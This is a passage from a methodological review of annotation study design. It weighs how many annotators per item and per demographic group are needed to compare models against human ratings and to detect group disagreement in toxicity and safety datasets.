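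The number of annotators needed depended on what the model had to predict. Training with 100 annotators per pair matched the human shares better than training on majority labels, and ten annotators per pair achieved 87% to 95% of that improvement. Predicting which pairs would divide people most required 20 to 50 annotators per pair. Kohli suggests that this is because the first measure depends mostly on the majority's share, which a few annotators can estimate well, while the second also depends on the sizes of the minorities.

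An exploratory test on the safety ratings in DICES-990 found the same pattern, though Kohli expects only the difference between measures, not the exact numbers, to carry over to other settings. The study did not compare groups of annotators. Its models also learned from 2,179 pairs, so errors in individual labels could partly average out, an advantage that someone scoring a single comment doesn't have. If ranking items by overall disagreement takes twenty to fifty annotators even with that advantage, attributing the disagreement to particular groups will probably take more.

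Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos state without qualification in their abstract that no more than twenty annotators per comment are needed. In the body of the paper they are more cautious, presenting the figure as an observation about their own datasets and acknowledging that the cost of annotation kept them from getting reliable estimates for individual items. Apunim averages over all the polarized comments in a dataset, which reduces the random error in each comment's score, so twenty annotators per comment may well give a steady average. The claim is much weaker when the goal is to identify which comments divide two groups.

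## The case for dozens of annotators per item

The largest published figures come from research on comparing AI models. A company may want to know which of two toxicity classifiers judges more like people do, so it scores both against human ratings of a set of items and picks the one with the better score. If the test set is too small, the worse model can score better by chance. Homan and colleagues, and Pandita and colleagues in *Forest vs Tree*, asked how many items and how many ratings per item are needed to make such a comparison reliable.

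Both papers use the p-value to judge reliability, which is how often two equally good models would differ by at least the observed amount. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. The papers' results matter for group differences because comparing a model's answers with people's answers resembles comparing one group's answers with another's. In both cases, a researcher has two small sets of ratings for each item and wants to know how much the underlying opinions differ.

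### How the simulation works

With real models, nobody knows for certain which one is better, so there is no way to check whether a test set gave the right answer. Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*, avoided this problem by simulating both the annotators and the models, so that they knew in advance which model should win. They used 1,000 items with five ratings each, which they considered typical of real test sets. The two later papers adapted their simulator to vary both numbers. It works as follows:

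1. Fit a probability distribution to a real dataset. The distribution describes how much items differ from one another and how much people disagree about each item.
2. Draw N items from this distribution and K human ratings for each item.
3. Draw K responses per item for model A from the same distribution as the human ratings. A is therefore as good as a model can be, and differs from the annotators only by chance.
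4. Draw K responses per item for model B after distorting its distribution by a set amount, ε.
5. Score A and B against the human ratings and take the difference.
6. Mix the responses of A and B, deal them out at random to two imaginary models, and score those. Many repetitions show how large a difference chance alone produces.
7. Calculate the p-value as the share of these chance differences that are at least as large as the difference between A and B. Average it over many simulated test sets, then repeat for other values of N and K.

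Since A really is better, the p-value should approach zero as the test set grows. A p-value that stays above 0.05 means the test set is too small for that metric.

An average p-value of 0.05 is a fairly lenient target. If the differences are normally distributed and vary as much in step 5 as in step 6, about one in four studies of that size would have a p-value above 0.05. Getting nine in ten below 0.05 would take about 60% more ratings.

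The two papers define ε differently, so their values are not comparable. Homan and colleagues treat ratings as points on a continuous scale and shift the average rating of each item by a random amount between −ε and ε. Pandita and colleagues treat ratings as categories, such as "toxic" and "not toxic", and calculate B's probabilities as

B's probabilities = (1 − ε) × people's probabilities + ε × random probabilities

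With ε = 0.3, 30% of B's responses come from a distribution that does not depend on what people think of the item.

### Five to ten ratings are too few for close comparisons

Homan and colleagues fitted their simulator to seven datasets, including the toxicity ratings of Kumar and colleagues. They concluded that five to ten ratings per item are not enough for many common metrics. With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 ratings per item to get a significant result for mean absolute error, which is the distance between the average human rating and the average model response, averaged over items. They note that test sets with that many ratings, 25,000 in total, are rare. They also found that shifting the budget towards more annotators per item, up to 100, could make a test more sensitive.

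These numbers depend heavily on how similar the two models are. The table gives the smallest budget at which mean absolute error reached significance, with the best K at that budget in brackets. Measuring Hate Speech has 39,565 comments, and HS-Brexit has 1,120 tweets about Brexit with six ratings each.

| Data | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 10,000 (100) | 2,000 (100) | 500 (50) |
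| Measuring Hate Speech | 20,000 (100) | 4,000 (10) | 200 (1) |
| HS-Brexit | not reached | 100,000 (100) | 10,000 (100) |

On Kumar and colleagues' data, halving the distortion took four or five times as many ratings. This is roughly what sampling theory predicts, since halving a standard error takes four times as many. *How Many Raters Do You Need?*, an earlier workshop paper from the same line of research, likewise found that comparing models far apart in quality takes fewer raters.

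The best K also varies. For Measuring Hate Speech, it falls from 100 to 1 as the models become easier to tell apart, so a single annotator per item is sometimes enough. The best K is often 100 partly because that appears to be the largest K tested in these runs. In a longer run on the data of Kumar and colleagues, the p-value kept improving beyond K = 100 before levelling off somewhere below 500.

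Homan and colleagues also found that keeping the individual ratings helps. When they resampled both the items and the ratings within each item, they got lower p-values than when they first averaged each item's ratings and resampled only the items. Researchers can't use the better method on a dataset that contains only one merged label per item, however many people rated each item.

### The best split depends on the metric

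Pandita and colleagues looked for the best way to divide a fixed budget between items and annotators. They tried nine budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with K ranging from 1 to 500, and scored the models with four metrics:

- *Accuracy* is the share of items on which the model's most common response matches the most common human rating.
- *Total variation* measures how far apart the human and model shares are for each answer, averaged over items. A model that answers "toxic" 70% of the time is therefore closer to an evenly divided public than one that always does.
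- *Wins* counts the items on which one model has a lower total variation than the other.
- *KL divergence* also compares whole distributions, but heavily penalises a model that almost never gives an answer that people do give.

The table shows their results at ε = 0.3 for the data of Kumar and colleagues and for DICES-350. The number of items is the budget divided by K.

| Metric | Kumar: budget | Kumar: best K | Kumar: items | DICES: budget | DICES: best K | DICES: items |
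|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Total variation | 1,000 | 120 | about 8 | 500 | 80 | about 6 |
| Wins | 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 20 | 50 |
| KL divergence | 1,000 | 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 300 | about 3 |

Pandita and colleagues found the smallest budget at which any K gave a significant result, and the "best K" columns report the K with the lowest p-value at that budget. These values are not minimum requirements, because smaller values of K may also have given significant results. For total variation on the data of Kumar and colleagues, the p-value at K = 120 was 0.015, so a smaller K could have a noticeably higher p-value and still be significant.

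Pandita and colleagues got a very different answer when they looked for the K that gave the narrowest confidence interval, and so the least uncertainty about the size of the difference between the models. At the same budgets, the interval for total variation was narrowest with five annotators per item on the data of Kumar and colleagues and seven on DICES. In their summary of this research, Korn and Welty advise that reliable results often require more than ten annotators per item. That advice fits the p-values for total variation, but not these confidence intervals or the accuracy results in the table.

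### Why extra annotators help some metrics and not others

The trade-off follows from a short calculation. Suppose a study gives each item a score and reports the average over N items. Let τ² be the variance of the true scores between items, and let σ² be the variance that a single rating adds. The variance of the average is

τ²/N + σ²/(NK)

If the budget is T = N × K, then N = T/K, and the variance becomes

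(Kτ² + σ²)/T

Adding annotators per item at a fixed budget raises the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so one annotator per item is always best for a score that is a plain average of ratings. More annotators are worth paying for only if they make the score itself better at separating the two models.

Suppose half of all people would call a comment toxic. Model A answers "toxic" half the time, as it should, and model B does so 70% of the time. With K human ratings and K responses from each model, the expected total variation distances between the human and model shares are as follows.

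| K | Distance from A to the human ratings | Distance from B to the human ratings | B's extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.246 | 0.289 | 0.043 |
| 20 | 0.125 | 0.213 | 0.088 |
| 100 | 0.056 | 0.200 | 0.144 |

With one rating per comment, the two models look equally good even if the study includes a million such comments, because any answer matches a random annotator half the time. The difference appears only with more ratings per comment, and it approaches its true value of 0.2 slowly. At a fixed budget, more ratings per comment means fewer comments, but each comment's score is more precise, so the random error from individual ratings stays roughly constant. The larger difference therefore lowers the p-value. The gain stops when there are so few comments that variation between them, the Kτ² term, becomes the main source of error. That term also explains why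 the narrowest confidence intervals came at a much smaller K.

Accuracy behaves differently because a majority label doesn't show how large the majority was. Suppose 90% of people would call a comment toxic, while model A does so 90% of the time and model B 70%. With one response each, A matches the human label 82% of the time and B 66%, a difference of 16 points. With 25 responses each, the majority label is almost always "toxic" for the annotators and both models, and the difference shrinks to about 2 points. Pandita and colleagues similarly explain that both models become more accurate as K grows and B catches up. For the same total number of responses, a study that collects 25 per comment can also cover only 1/25 as many comments. This agrees with Dorner and Hardt's theorem, which favours single labels.

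When people are evenly divided on a comment, accuracy can't distinguish model A from model B, however many annotators (K) label it. The majority label is then random, and each model matches it half the time. Majority labels therefore can't be used to tell whether a model reflects a divided public.

The wins metric falls between the two. With one yes/no rating per item, a model wins exactly when it matches the annotator and the other model does not, so the difference in wins equals the difference in accuracy. This is why wins and accuracy have the same p-value, budget and best K on the data of Kumar and colleagues. With more ratings, wins starts to reflect differences in the shares, but it does not measure how much closer the winning model was.

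KL divergence needs the most annotators. Without an adjustment, it is infinite when people give an answer that the model never gives, and an answer can easily be missing by chance when there are few responses.

The best K also depends on the number of answer categories. In simulations by Pandita and colleagues where one answer was more common than the others, the best K for accuracy was 1 with two categories, 2 with three, 4 with four, 10 with five and 80 with twelve. When there are many possible answers, one person's choice is a poor guide to the most popular one. The toxicity ratings by Kumar and colleagues use a five-point scale, but the simulation reduced them to two categories, which favours a small K. More categories do not always require a larger K, however, since a real dataset of job-related tweets with five categories did best at K = 1.

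The calculation assumes that only ratings cost money. If items are expensive to create, for example because someone has to hold a long conversation with a chatbot, the best split shifts towards more annotators on fewer items. Dorner and Hardt recognise this as one of the exceptions to their theorem.

### From comparing models to comparing groups

The reasoning about metrics applies to groups much better than the specific numbers do. The average signed gap between two groups is an average of ratings, so a fixed budget is best spent on many items with few annotators each. The typical size of the gap behaves like total variation, in that small samples inflate it even when the two groups have identical views, just as they inflate model A's distance from the human ratings in the table above.

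The budgets are harder to transfer because they cover only the human ratings and treat the models' responses as free. In a comparison between two groups of people, both groups must be paid, so K = 80 in the simulation corresponds to 80 people from each group, or 160 per item.

The simulations also leave out annotators' demographics, so they cannot distinguish a comment on which women and men disagree from one that divides each group internally. Their recommended K also doesn't specify how many annotators come from the smaller group. Even 120 annotators drawn at random from a pool like that of Kumar and colleagues would include only about 19 LGBTQ+ people. On an evenly divided comment, the estimated gap between those 19 and the other 101 would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.25.

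Both papers also treat ratings on different items as independent, the assumption that Pandita and colleagues criticised in their May 2026 study. Homan and colleagues point out that this would be valid if each person rated only one item, which is rare in annotation.

For most datasets, the simulations also extrapolate far beyond the real ratings. Kumar and colleagues collected five ratings per comment, and the simulator uses them to predict results for 100 or more. Homan and colleagues fitted a distribution to the observed averages, which probably exaggerates how much comments differ, because the average of five ratings varies more between comments than the true average does. They also chose the shape of the distribution for each dataset by eye. Pandita and colleagues used a Bayesian fit, which *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation* (Pandita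 and Homan, 2026) describes as more robust with small samples.

The recommendation of 120 annotators for about eight comments also depends on how the simulator makes model B worse. It distorts B's responses by the same rule on every item, so a handful of items is enough to reveal the fault. A real model might do well on insults and badly on antisemitic conspiracy theories, and eight comments could easily miss one of the two. Group differences can also vary with the kind of post. In the study by Sap and colleagues, conservatives were more lenient than liberals on one kind and stricter on another. A researcher looking for such patterns needs many more than eight comments, even if fewer would be enough for a significance test. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore other ways of making B worse, which they consider important.

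They also did not check their recommendations on newly collected data. Doing so would have required several datasets with more ratings than necessary, which they say their lab could not afford. In July 2026, Pandita and Homan still listed this validation as future work.

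## The case for more people per group

For measuring the average difference between two groups over a whole dataset, the number of different people in each group matters more than the number of annotators per item. Pooling ratings over many items makes the average more precise, but much less so when the same few people rate every item.

### The variance of an average gap

Suppose R people from each of two groups rate all N items. The observed average gap then varies for three reasons:

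- Some people are stricter than others in their group. The *person variance* measures how widely people's own averages spread around the group's average.
- A person's rating of a particular item also departs from what their general strictness would predict. The *residual variance* measures these departures.
- The gap between the groups is larger on some items than on others, so the average depends on which items the researcher happened to choose.

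The variance of the average gap is

2(person variance)/R + 2(residual variance)/(RN) + (variance of the gap between items)/N

Averaging one person's ratings over N items divides the residual variance by N but does not reduce the person variance, because a strict person is strict in every rating. Averaging over R people then divides both variances by R. The formula has 2s because each group contributes its own error. It has no term for the items' general toxicity because both groups rate the same items, so that toxicity cancels when one group's average is subtracted from the other's.

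For example, yes/no ratings might have a person variance of 0.03, a residual variance of 0.15 and a variance of 0.02 across items in the gap between groups. A person variance of 0.03 means that individual people's average ratings have a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points within a group.

| People per group | Items | Person term | Residual term | Item term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
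| 50 | 350 | 0.00120 | 0.00002 | 0.00006 | 0.036 |
| 50 | 700 | 0.00120 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 350 | 0.00060 | 0.00001 | 0.00006 | 0.026 |

Doubling either the items or the people doubles the number of ratings, but only adding people reduces the standard error much. With fifty people per group, even an unlimited number of items would leave the standard error just under 0.035. Treating the 35,000 ratings in the first row as if they came from 35,000 different people would give a standard error of 0.009, a quarter of the correct value.

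Each person can rate only some of the items. If people share the items out evenly, the person variance is still divided by the number of people in each group, the residual variance by the number of ratings from each group, and the variance of the gap by the number of items. The next table compares four ways of collecting 35,000 ratings, with equal numbers from each group on every item.

| People per group | Items each person rates | Items in total | Annotators per item | Standard error |
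|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 350 | 350 | 100 | 0.036 |
| 500 | 35 | 350 | 100 | 0.014 |
| 500 | 35 | 35 | 1,000 | 0.027 |
| 875 | 20 | 8,750 | 4 | 0.009 |

The study with only four annotators per item has the smallest standard error, although it could not show which items divide the groups. The first two studies have the same items and number of annotators per item, yet one is more than twice as precise as the other. The number of annotators per item is therefore a very poor predictor of how precisely a study measures an average gap.

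The formula assumes that each person is equally strict about every kind of item. If someone is strict about swearing but lenient about political insults, having that person rate more kinds of item averages out some of their strictness, so extra items help more than the tables show.

### Simulations that keep track of people

The simulations behind the recommendation of dozens of annotators per item treated each rating as if it came from a new person. In their May 2026 study, Pandita and colleagues measured how much this matters by resampling real ratings in three ways:

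1. *People and items.* They drew random items and random people, and used each chosen person's ratings of all the chosen items. A strict person therefore stayed strict throughout. This requires a dataset in which everyone rated everything, so they used it only on DICES-350.
2. *People within each item.* For each item, they made a separate random draw from the people who had rated it. This breaks the link between one person's ratings of different items.
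3. *Batches.* They drew batches of twenty comments from the data of Kumar and colleagues, then drew comments and people within each batch. This preserves the link within a batch.

They then looked for the smallest budget at which a good model scored significantly better than a distorted copy. For a distortion of 30%, the table compares the second method, which ignores who gave each rating, with whichever of the other two suited the dataset. Mean absolute error is the average difference between the human and model shares for each answer.

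| Data and metric | Budget, ignoring people | Budget, tracking people | Best K, ignoring people | Best K, tracking people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar, accuracy | 500 | 2,500 | 1 | 1 |
| Kumar, mean absolute error | 500 | 1,000 | 9 | 20 |
| DICES, accuracy | 5,000 | 5,000 | 40 | 40 |
| DICES, mean absolute error | 1,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 100 |

Tracking individual raters in the simulation raised the required budget on the Kumar data by a factor of two to five. The DICES budgets in the table did not change, but the p-values rose (from 0.019 to 0.045 for accuracy). With a smaller distortion of 20%, 25,000 ratings were enough for accuracy on DICES when the simulation ignored individual raters, but the largest budget, 50,000, was not enough when it tracked them.

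The variance formula helps to explain why the best K jumps from 40 to 100 on DICES. When everyone rates every item, K is also the total number of people in the study, so adding items brings in nobody new. In the Kumar data, each new batch of comments comes with new annotators, so a researcher can add people without raising K. The true optimum on DICES could be higher than 100, because that was the largest K that Pandita and colleagues tried.

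The finding that a K of 20 was best on the Kumar data needs some caution, because only five people rated each batch. A simulated panel of twenty repeats those five people, so it cannot show what twenty different people would have added. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that oversampling a small pool is a poor substitute for collecting more ratings.

Pandita and Homan also leave demographic groups to future work. In their July 2026 thesis proposal, they ask how the diversity of annotators affects the amount of data needed, and sketch a model with separate parameters for each annotator and each item. They do not yet report results for gaps between groups.

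### Most differences between people lie within groups

Demographic groups explain very little of the variance between people, so sorting people into groups does little to reduce it. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, fitted statistical models to eight safety datasets. Their basic model estimated how much ratings vary between people and between items. They then added age, gender and, where available, ethnicity, and checked how far the variance between people fell.

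Adding people's recorded traits to the model reduced the variance between people by 5.25% on average. The reduction was 7.4% for DICES-990 and only 0.8% for D3, a dataset of offensiveness ratings by about 4,300 people in 21 countries. Roughly 95% of the variance therefore remained among people with the same recorded traits. The traits still significantly improved the model's fit in six of the eight datasets, so the group differences were real.

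Other research supports the same conclusion. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained language models to predict how each of 5,002 annotators in the Kumar data would label a comment. Adding the annotators' demographic groups to the models did not significantly improve the predictions, and randomly shuffled groups worked about as well as the real ones. The models were trained on at least some of each person's ratings, so group membership probably added little information.

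*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) reports that, in offensiveness ratings, the agreement rate for pairs of annotators from the same group was within 3.1 percentage points of the rate for pairs from different groups. Overall agreement was 63% to 71%. According to the paper, such small differences can still be visible in averages, because averaging reduces individual variation but not the systematic difference between groups.

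These results give a rough idea of how many people a study needs. Suppose a trait splits people into two equal groups and explains 5% of the variance between people. With the illustrative variances above, the average gap between the groups would be about 0.08, and a study with 350 items would need about 80 people per group to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. A single trait may explain less, since the average of 5.25% is for several traits together. If it explained only 2%, the gap would be about 0.05 and the study would need about 240 people per group.

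### Many people or many posts

Sap and colleagues ran two studies, one with many raters per post and one with few. In the first, 641 people each rated the same 15 hand-picked posts, of which five were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained swearing. In the second, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people per post. After they discarded ratings from people who failed an attention check, 3,171 ratings remained, or about 18 per person.

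The table shows how people's traits and beliefs were related to how offensive they rated the anti-Black posts. In the first study, r is a correlation and d is a difference measured in standard deviations. In the second, β is a coefficient from a regression that allows for differences between people.

| Trait or belief | 641 people, 5 posts | 173 people, 113 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative rather than liberal | r = −0.37 | not significant |
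| Woman rather than man | d = 0.32 | not significant |
| Black rather than White | d = 0.30 | not significant |
| Racist beliefs | r = −0.51 | β = −0.13 |
| Belief that hate speech is harmful | r = 0.45 | β = 0.12, just short of significant |
| Support for free offensive speech | r = −0.39 | not significant |
| Altruism | r = 0.38 | not significant |

The second study's smaller number of participants is enough to explain why the effects of race and gender disappeared. It had about 35 Black and 131 White participants. Even if it had measured each person's views as precisely as the first study, a difference of d = 0.30 between these groups would have been about 1.6 standard errors from zero. The gender difference would have been about 2.1 standard errors from zero, which is unlikely to remain significant after correction for testing many traits at once.

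It explains the disappearance of the political effect less well. A correlation of −0.37 among 173 people would be about five standard errors from zero. Each person rated only three or four anti-Black posts on average, and different people rated different ones, so their averages were noisier than in the first study. But this noise alone would probably not hide such a strong effect.

The posts are a likely reason. In the first study, conservatives rated anti-Black posts as less offensive than liberals did, but posts with swearing as more offensive (r = 0.17). The anti-Black posts in the second study could also contain swearing or slurs, so the two tendencies may have partly cancelled out. The effects of beliefs are even harder to compare, because the first study measured each belief with a full questionnaire and the second used a single question. Also, the coefficients describe single ratings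 while the correlations describe each person's average, so the two aren't directly comparable.

Some effects, however, were clearer in the second study, which had fewer people. For posts in African American English, the link between conservatism and ratings of racism was weak in the first study (r = 0.08, just short of significant) but clear in the second (β = 0.21). The second study had 270 of these posts, while the first had five.

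Recruiting more people reduces the standard error only up to a point. If the gap between groups has the illustrative variance of 0.02 across items, the standard error with five posts is at least 0.063, however many people rate them. Sap and colleagues' first study therefore measures precisely how groups differ on its own posts, but much less reliably how they differ on anti-Black posts or African American English in general.

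### A regression on 17,280 people

Kumar and colleagues had many people and many comments. They counted how many comments each participant called toxic, and used a quasi-binomial regression to relate this count to the participant's traits, experiences and opinions. The regression also estimates how much more these counts vary than they would if everyone were equally strict.

The odds ratio for LGBTQ+ participants, 1.64, has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.58 to 1.71. Its standard error is 0.020 on the model's logarithmic scale. If the ratings had been independent, a simple comparison of the two groups would have given a standard error of 0.007 to 0.009. The reported standard error is more than twice as large, which suggests that the regression accounted for differences in strictness between raters.

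The standard errors also show how precision depends on the number of people. Every comment had five annotators, but the standard error was 5.8 times as large for nonbinary participants (0.116) as for LGBTQ+ participants. In the sample that Orlikowski and colleagues drew from this dataset, 23 of 5,002 people were nonbinary, while about 800 would be LGBTQ+ if the sample matched the full survey. Standard errors generally shrink with the square root of the number of people, and the square root of 800/23 is 5.9, so the number of people accounts for almost all of the difference in precision.

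With so many people, even very small differences become detectable. The appendix gives a p-value of 0.001 for the difference between women and men, although women's odds were 0.95 times men's. But the main text reports no significant gender difference, which contradicts the paper's threshold of p < 0.01.

The regression has no term for individual comments. This should not bias the comparison much, because participants rated random comments and no group was systematically given more toxic ones, but it does change what the odds ratio means. Suppose one comment offends 10% of non-LGBTQ+ people and another offends 70%, and LGBTQ+ people have exactly twice the odds of being offended by each. Averaged over the two comments, the shares are 40% and about 50%, which gives an odds ratio of 1.52 instead of 2. The reported 1.64 also pools comments, so the typical odds ratio on a single comment is probably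 higher.

Ignoring differences between people or items can matter more in other datasets. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) compares a simple regression on labelled tweets with one that adds terms for annotators and tweets. In the fuller model, gender had no significant effect on the labels.

### Many ratings from few people

DICES-350 has many ratings from each person but only 104 people, the reverse of the Kumar data. To test whether its groups differ, Prabhakaran and colleagues used a permutation test. They kept each person's ratings together, randomly swapped the demographic profiles between people, and recalculated their agreement scores. They counted a result as significant if few of the shuffled scores were as extreme as the real one. This test treats the person as the unit, so 350 ratings from one person do not count as 350 independent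 opinions.

The group association index divides agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else, so a value above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. Neither age nor gender had a significant effect by itself. Among the racial groups, only Latine annotators had a significant index (1.14). Five combinations of race and gender also had significant indices, with values from 0.54 for Asian women to 1.26 for White men.

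Only the index for White men remained significant after a correction for the number of tests, and it is based on nine people. The uncorrected results are also weaker evidence than they appear to be, because the published formula counts only shuffled scores on the same side as the real score. This gives a group with no real difference about a 10% chance of a p-value below 0.05, instead of the usual 5%.

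Prabhakaran and colleagues also analysed D3, which has about 24 annotators per item but 4,309 people in total. Annotators aged 18 to 30 in D3 had an index of 1.07, which was significant even after correction. Men in DICES-350 also had an index of 1.07, but it was not significant. A difference of this size was therefore detectable in D3 but not in DICES-350, even though D3 has less than a quarter as many annotators per item. The comparison is imperfect because D3 also has four times as many ratings and thirteen times as many items.

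A multilevel model is another way to keep track of people. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, fitted such models to the whole DICES collection, with 252 people and 1,340 conversations. The basic structure is

rating = overall level + person's offset + conversation's offset + effects of demographic traits + residual

*Who and What?* (2026) describes each annotator's offset as their starting baseline. The model estimates how widely these baselines vary and uses that estimate to calculate the uncertainty in a trait's effect. Saakyan and colleagues prefer this approach to agreement-based scores because it can use all the ratings together and does not need a large sample from every combination of traits.

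The offsets for people and conversations alone accounted for 59% of the variation in ratings. Adding demographic traits and the phase of data collection raised this to only 60%, because the offsets already accounted for most of the differences that the traits could explain. Race and gender had no clear effects separately, but their combinations did. East Asian women, for example, were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation as unsafe. Age also had a clear effect, although the paper's text and a figure caption disagree about its direction.

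These findings partly agree with the permutation tests, but the two analyses share data and several authors, so they are not independent evidence. A multilevel model also cannot make up for having few people in a group, and only 24 East Asian and ten Indigenous annotators took part. In one of the largest estimated differences, people in the "Other" racial category were 2.6 times as likely as White annotators not to choose "safe". That category had seven members, four of them Middle Eastern or North African and two who had declined to state their race. More ratings from these seven people would make their views clearer but would reveal little about anyone else's.

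### How many items to give each person

Each person should still rate more than one item, even though the argument for more people, taken to its extreme, suggests one item each. With only one rating per person, researchers could not separate the person variance from the residual variance, and they would find it hard to spot careless annotators. In their 2023 study, Homan and colleagues removed 31 people after checking for unusually frequent disagreement, repeated identical answers, or unusual completion times. The first two checks require many ratings from each person.

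Recruiting new people also costs more than collecting extra ratings from people who have already signed up. Sap and colleagues paid $4.33 per person in their first study, or about 29 cents for each of the 15 ratings, because participants also answered long questionnaires about their beliefs. Kumar and colleagues paid about five cents a rating.

If each new person has a fixed cost and each rating has a further cost, the number of items per person that gives the smallest standard error for the money is

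√( (cost per person / cost per rating) × (residual variance / person variance) )

This assumes that the study has enough different items that the variation between them is unimportant. With the illustrative variances, a fixed cost of $1 per person and five cents per rating, the best number of items per person is ten. If the fixed cost were $4, it would be twenty. Having each person rate 350 items, as in DICES-350, is very inefficient for measuring an average gap, although it does provide over a hundred opinions on every conversation.

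## Disagreement on one comment or across a dataset

Even a precisely measured average gap can be zero when the two groups disagree about every comment, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Estimating how large the gaps typically are takes a different number of annotators than identifying which comments have them.

### How opposite gaps cancel

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos object to merging ratings from different comments. In their simulation, women and men disagree about which of two comments is toxic. On each comment, the women's ratings peak at one point on the scale and the men's at another. After merging, each gender has high ratings from one comment and low ratings from the other, so both have the same two peaks. A researcher would conclude that each gender is divided and that the two do not differ.

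The same thing happens with yes/no ratings if 70% of group A and 30% of group B would call one comment toxic and the shares are reversed on another. The gaps of +0.4 and −0.4 cancel, and half of each group's merged ratings are "toxic". Recruiting a thousand annotators per group would not reveal the disagreement, because the merged shares are equal.

The opposite tendencies that Sap and colleagues found among conservatives could cancel in this way. Their larger set had 113 anti-Black posts and 270 posts in African American English. If the gap between conservatives and liberals were −0.2 on the anti-Black posts and +0.1 on the others (invented figures), the average gap over all 383 posts would be about +0.01, even though the two groups differed by at least 0.1 on every post. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) likewise describes annotators whose disagreements balanced out,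 with no marked trend towards over- or underestimating hate. It also reports that some groups' ratings depended on the target of the hate. Transgender women, for example, were especially sensitive to hate against gay, lesbian and bisexual people.

Apunim avoids the cancellation by scoring each comment before averaging, but it needs at least three annotators per group, while the squared gap needs only two.

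### Correcting the squared gap

Squaring removes the minus signs, so gaps of +0.4 and −0.4 both become 0.16. The difficulty is that chance errors also become positive. On average, the squared observed gap equals

(true gap)² + pA(1 − pA)/nA + pB(1 − pB)/nB

The last two terms are the sampling variance of the gap. With shares of 0.7 and 0.3 and two annotators from each group, each term is 0.105, so they add up to 0.21. The squared observed gap therefore averages 0.37, more than twice the true value of 0.16.

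Researchers can estimate the sampling variance from the ratings and subtract it. After correction for small groups, each group contributes p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1) to this variance, where p̂ is the observed share among the group's n annotators. *An Improved Fst Estimator* derives the bias that makes this correction necessary in population genetics, where researchers compare how common a gene variant is in two populations.

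With two annotators per group, the estimate for a group is 0.25 if its members disagree and zero if they agree. The table lists every possible outcome for a comment with true shares of 0.7 and 0.3.

| Ratings from the two pairs | Probability | Squared observed gap | Estimated sampling variance | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs unanimous, same answer | 8.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both pairs unanimous, opposite answers | 24.8% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
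| One pair unanimous, one split | 48.7% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Both pairs split | 17.6% | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average | | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

The corrected values average exactly 0.16, but no single comment gets that value. Some get −0.5, even though a true squared gap can't be negative. Analysts need to keep these negative values, because replacing them with zeros would raise the average to 0.25. The square root of the corrected average, here 0.4, is a reasonable measure of how large the gaps typically are. There is no equally simple correction for the average absolute gap.

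If typical gaps are about 0.2 and opinion is close to evenly divided, this method needs roughly 950 comments, with two annotators per group, to have an 80% chance of showing that the gaps are not all zero. If typical gaps are 0.1, it needs about 15,000. With two white conservatives and two white liberals on each of Sap and colleagues' 571 posts, the standard error of the average squared gap would be about 0.02. A true value of 0.04 (a typical gap of 0.2) would therefore be only about two standard errors from zero.

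Using two annotators per group is also an inefficient way to measure the typical gap. The next table shows what 20,000 ratings would achieve if the true gaps were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, which makes the average squared gap 0.04.

| Annotators per group | Comments | Standard error of the average squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.0046 |
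| 10 | 1,000 | 0.0041 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.0050 |

Squaring a gap also squares its error, so when groups are tiny, doubling the annotators on each comment cuts the largest part of the variance to about a quarter. Halving the number of comments to keep the total number of ratings fixed only doubles it. Ten annotators per group therefore give a smaller standard error than two, and a study with two per group would need 2.8 times as many ratings to match that error. With fifty per group, the study covers so few comments that differences between comments become the main source of error.

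These figures treat ratings as independent. If the same people rate many comments, the corrected average is still unbiased, but it varies more from study to study.

### What two per group leave unknown

Economists use the same reasoning to study discrimination by employers. In *Audits as Evidence*, Kline and Walters (2019) reanalysed experiments in which researchers sent fictitious job applications under names that suggested the applicant's race or gender. A job corresponds to a comment, an application to an annotator, and a callback to a "toxic" rating. They proved that two applications per group are enough to calculate how widely the gap in callback rates varies between jobs. Across the three experiments, the standard deviation of this gap was on average about twice the average gap, so an average alone would have missed most of the variation.

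Their proof also implies that with n applications per group, researchers can calculate averages of powers of each group's callback rate only up to the nth power. Two annotators per group are therefore enough to calculate the average squared gap, but not the shape of the distribution of gaps. For example, the average squared gap is 0.04 if every comment has a gap of 0.2 in either direction, and also if a quarter of comments have gaps of 0.4 and the rest have none. The average fourth power of the gap would distinguish these cases (0.0016 against 0.0064), but estimating it without further assumptions requires four annotators per group.

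### Do the groups object to the same comments?

Researchers can also pool comments by asking whether the two groups find the same ones toxic. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, proposed a score for comparing two sets of annotators who rated the same items. For yes/no ratings, it works as follows:

1. Pair each annotator in A with each annotator in B on the same comment, and find the share of pairs who disagree.
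2. Find the share who disagree when the two ratings come from randomly chosen comments.
3. Subtract the ratio of these shares from one. This gives the agreement between the groups beyond chance.
4. Calculate the agreement within each group, and divide the result of step 3 by the square root of the product of the two.

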